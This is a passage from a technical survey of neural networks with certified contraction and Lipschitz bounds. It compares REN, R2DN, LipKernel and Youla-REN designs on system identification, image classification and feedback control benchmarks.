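Revay and colleagues tested RENs on recordings of an F-16 fighter on the ground, made while a device shook one wing and three accelerometers measured the response. The researchers trained on four of the seven recordings and tested on the other three, and gave every model about 118,000 parameters. The error is the root-mean-square difference between prediction and measurement, as a share of the size of the signal. The sensitivity is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a gradient search found, so it is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

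| Lipschitz bound γ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity found, acyclic | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Error, acyclic | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Error, full D₁₁ | 30.3% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

With the bound set to γ = 10, the true Lipschitz constant lies between 8.8 and 10, so the certificate is much tighter than LipSDP bounds for deep networks trained without one. The small gap suggests that the trained network is nearly as sensitive as the bound allows. Compared with training without a bound, γ = 10 almost doubles the error, while γ = 60 raises it by only about 2 points.

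Requiring only contraction did not reduce accuracy on this task. The REN without a prescribed γ predicted slightly better than an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control its memory. An ordinary recurrent network was typically about ten times as sensitive as the REN. The implicit layer improved accuracy, since the earlier model with D₁₁ = 0 had an error of 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for the REN, but allowing cycles in D₁₁ did not help.

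Contraction is especially useful for estimating the state of a machine from a few measurements. Revay and colleagues train a REN to predict the next true state from the present state, the input and the measurement. If its predictions are exact, the machine's true trajectory is one of the REN's own trajectories, and contraction pulls every other estimate towards it. If each prediction is off by at most e, the estimation error eventually falls below

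2e/(1 − α) · √(λ_max/λ_min),

where α is the contraction factor per step and the λs are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. For α = 0.9 and P = I, that is 20 times the one-step error. In a simulated chemical reaction along a rod, with one sensor in the middle, the estimates converged to the true state at all 51 grid points. A plain simulation started from the wrong state did not.

### Removing the implicit layer

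An acyclic REN computes its neurons one by one, while graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set D₁₁ to zero and replace the activation functions with a whole feedforward network g whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1:

v = C₁x + D₁₂u + b_v,  w = g(v).

The proof then uses a small-gain argument, which requires the linear part to have a gain below 1 from w to v. A construction like the one above guarantees this for any values of the free parameters. Other researchers had already found ways to build the network g.

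The small-gain test failed on the contracting loop x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x) until a loop transformation moved part of φ into the linear block. Training can make such a change by itself because it determines both g and the linear part.

For the same number of parameters, g can also have more neurons than an implicit layer. An implicit layer with k neurons has about k² weights, while a network with k neurons in total across L layers has about k²/L, so a ten-layer network can have about three times as many neurons for the same number of weights. The network g can also contain suitably limited attention layers, which no implicit layer of scalar activation functions can represent.

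Barbara and colleagues compared the two designs on the tasks from the REN paper and on two image tasks in which the network reads a picture pixel by pixel. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These are the computing times for a trained network:

| Task | REN | R2DN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibrations, per time step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 |
| State estimation, per time step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 |
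| Feedback control, per time step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 |
| MNIST, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 |

R2DN was slightly less accurate than a REN on the F-16 and CIFAR-10 tasks and better at state estimation. These experiments covered only contraction. The version with a prescribed Lipschitz bound requires D₂₂ = 0, which may reduce accuracy when the bound is tight. Barbara and colleagues have not yet compared this version with a REN.

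In both designs the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of states. Barbara and colleagues suggest two changes that would make the growth linear: replacing XᵀX with a product of thin matrices plus a diagonal, or running many small linear systems side by side. They leave testing these changes to future work.

### Convolutional networks

For feedforward networks, the simplest way to guarantee a Lipschitz bound of 1 is to limit the norm of every weight matrix to 1, but this can make the network much less sensitive than the bound allows. The two-neuron network that approximates the cosine has a LipSDP bound of 1, although both its weight matrices have norm √2. If both norms are at most 1, a symmetric bump made from two tanh neurons cannot be steeper than ½.

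Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, fitted a network with norm-1 weights to the same cosine curve, and it falls only from 0.76 at x = 0 to 0.41 at x = π/2, where the cosine falls from 1 to 0. Their own method constrains neighbouring layers jointly. Each layer receives a matrix L₋ from the layer before it and passes on a matrix L, and its weights guarantee that

|LΔy| ≤ |L₋Δu|

for any change Δu in its input and the resulting change Δy in its output. Chaining these inequalities from the first layer to the last gives the Lipschitz bound of the whole network. The single layers may stretch some directions as long as later layers shrink them.

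For a fully connected layer, the weights come from free matrices Y and Z through the Cayley transform:

M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ,  U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M),  V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

These always satisfy UᵀU + VᵀV = I. With single numbers in place of matrices, U and V are the two coordinates of a point on the unit circle. If G is any invertible diagonal matrix, then

W = √2 G⁻¹VᵀL₋,  L = √2 UG

satisfy the layer's matrix inequality exactly. For a convolutional layer, Pauli and colleagues again treat the filter as a linear system, and the free parameters determine its entries directly.

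Once training ends, the layer is therefore an ordinary convolution. Two competing methods, Sandwich and Orthogon, guarantee the bound by computing convolutions through Fourier transforms, which made their layers 100 to 1,000 times slower to run. The table below shows the trade-off between accuracy and guarantee on MNIST images of 32 by 32 pixels. The last two columns give the share of test images for which the Lipschitz bound proves that no change of the stated length alters a correct answer.

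| Network | Bound | Test accuracy | Certified, length 0.14 | Certified, length 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| LipKernel | 2 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| Orthogon | 2 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |

With a bound of 2, LipKernel loses 0.8 points of accuracy but provides a proof for 93.6 percent of the test images. Lowering the bound to 1 reduces both the accuracy and the share of images with a proof, because the margins shrink faster than the bound. The loss of accuracy also depends on the architecture. A second design, with average pooling, reached an accuracy of 99.3 percent without a bound, 97.1 percent with a bound of 4 and 91.7 percent with a bound of 1.

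Attacks gave a less clear result than certificates. Under an attack of length 1, the ordinary network classified 69.5 percent of the images correctly, and LipKernel with a bound of 2 classified 89.8 percent correctly. Under an attack of length 3, the ordinary network scored 59.6 percent and LipKernel with a bound of 4 scored 39.7 percent. The ordinary network may be less robust than this suggests, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

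### All contracting weights in one formula

RENs work in discrete time. For the continuous-time firing-rate network x' = −x + φ(Wx + Bu), Gokhale and colleagues found a formula for all the weight matrices that pass their contraction test for slopes from 0 to 1. Eliminating one block of the matrix inequality leaves

(P + WᵀQ)Q⁻¹(P + QW) ≤ 4(1 − c)P,

where c is the contraction rate and Q is the diagonal multiplier. This limits the size of Q^{−½}(P + QW), so that matrix must equal 2√(1 − c) SP^½ for some S that lengthens no vector. Solving for W gives

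W = 2√(1 − c) Q^{−½}SP^½ − Q⁻¹P.

Every positive diagonal Q, positive definite P and permitted S gives a valid W, and every valid W has this form. For a single neuron, the formula produces exactly the weights up to 1 − c. To train without constraints, Gokhale and colleagues write P as YᵀY + εI and S as X(I + XᵀX)^{−½}, where X and Y are free.

They used the formula in an image classifier that computes the equilibrium x\* = φ(W(u)x\* + b(u)). Small networks calculate the free parameters from the image u, so each image has its own weight matrix, and all these matrices are contracting. The table compares the classifier with monDEQ, an earlier implicit network whose weights guarantee a unique equilibrium:

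| Task | Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | monDEQ | 84,000 | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Gokhale and colleagues | 89,000 | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | monDEQ | 172,000 | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 78.27% |
| CIFAR-10, with altered copies of the training images | monDEQ | 854,000 | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with altered copies of the training images | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 82.30% |

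The new network reaches the same accuracy as the largest monDEQ with less than a sixth of the parameters. The comparison does not separate the effect of the larger set of weight matrices from that of letting the weights depend on the image. Letting the weights depend on the image also weakens the guarantee. Every image still has a unique equilibrium, but no single Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to hold for all images, so the network has no certified radius of the kind LipKernel provides. An earlier implicit network with a global Lipschitz bound, by Revay, Wang and Manchester, reached 98.2 percent accuracy on MNIST and 71.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

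Gokhale and colleagues also used the formula to model two connected water tanks. They fitted a contracting network with eight tanh neurons to data from the tanks, then solved a matrix inequality to find an integral controller, which keeps adjusting its command as long as an error remains. In simulation, the output followed the desired level. The proof requires a sufficiently small controller gain and covers only the fitted model, not the tanks.

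### Stabilizing controllers

A contracting network can still destabilize a machine when the two form a loop. The Youla parameterization, which control engineers have used since the 1970s for linear controllers, avoids this by changing what the network receives as its input. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d, where d is a disturbance, and the command u = −Kx already stabilizes it. The controller runs a model of the plant with state x̂ and adds the output v of a network Q to the command:

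x̂⁺ = (A − BK)x̂ + Bv

v = Q(x − x̂),  u = −Kx + v.

Subtracting the model from the plant gives

x̃⁺ = (A − BK)x̃ + d,  x̃ = x − x̂.

The network's output v has cancelled, so Q's input depends on disturbances but not on Q's own output. This leaves no feedback loop for Q to destabilize, so any contracting Q gives a contracting closed loop. If Q is linear, this construction yields every stabilizing linear controller.

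When the model is inaccurate, v does affect x̃. If the gain from v to x̃ is at most α, the small-gain theorem requires a Lipschitz bound on Q below 1/α, which a REN can guarantee. Wang and Manchester (2021) tried this in *Youla-REN* on a linearized model of a pendulum balancing on a cart. The pendulum's mass was uncertain, between 0.2 and 2 times the cart's mass, and the permitted Lipschitz bound for Q was 60.

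One experiment compared networks of about 255,000 parameters by their excess cost over the best controller for a known mass. A REN came within 0.55 percent, while an LSTM in its place was 7.72 percent above the best controller and an ordinary recurrent network was 9.31 percent above it. A recurrent network with ReLUs and no limit on its gain became unstable during training. The REN's stability guarantee improved performance here, probably because training never had to recover from unstable controllers.

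Feeding the state x directly into the REN, without the model, worked less well. The network then forms a loop with the whole plant instead of only the model error, so the small-gain theorem allowed a Lipschitz bound of only about 6.

Stability also no longer depends on the cost function. Wang and Manchester trained one controller to minimize only the squared command. A command of zero would do this but let the pendulum fall. No controller in the class can let it fall, so training produced one that keeps it up with small commands.

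The Youla construction needs a stabilizing gain K. Junnarkar and colleagues do not need one, and they also allow nonlinear plants. They change variables to make the closed-loop stability condition convex, and for a linear plant the new condition is equivalent to the original. After gradient steps that improve the controller, they solve a convex optimization problem to move its parameters back into the stabilizing set. The reward can be arbitrary, but training again requires solving matrix inequalities, which direct parameterization avoids.
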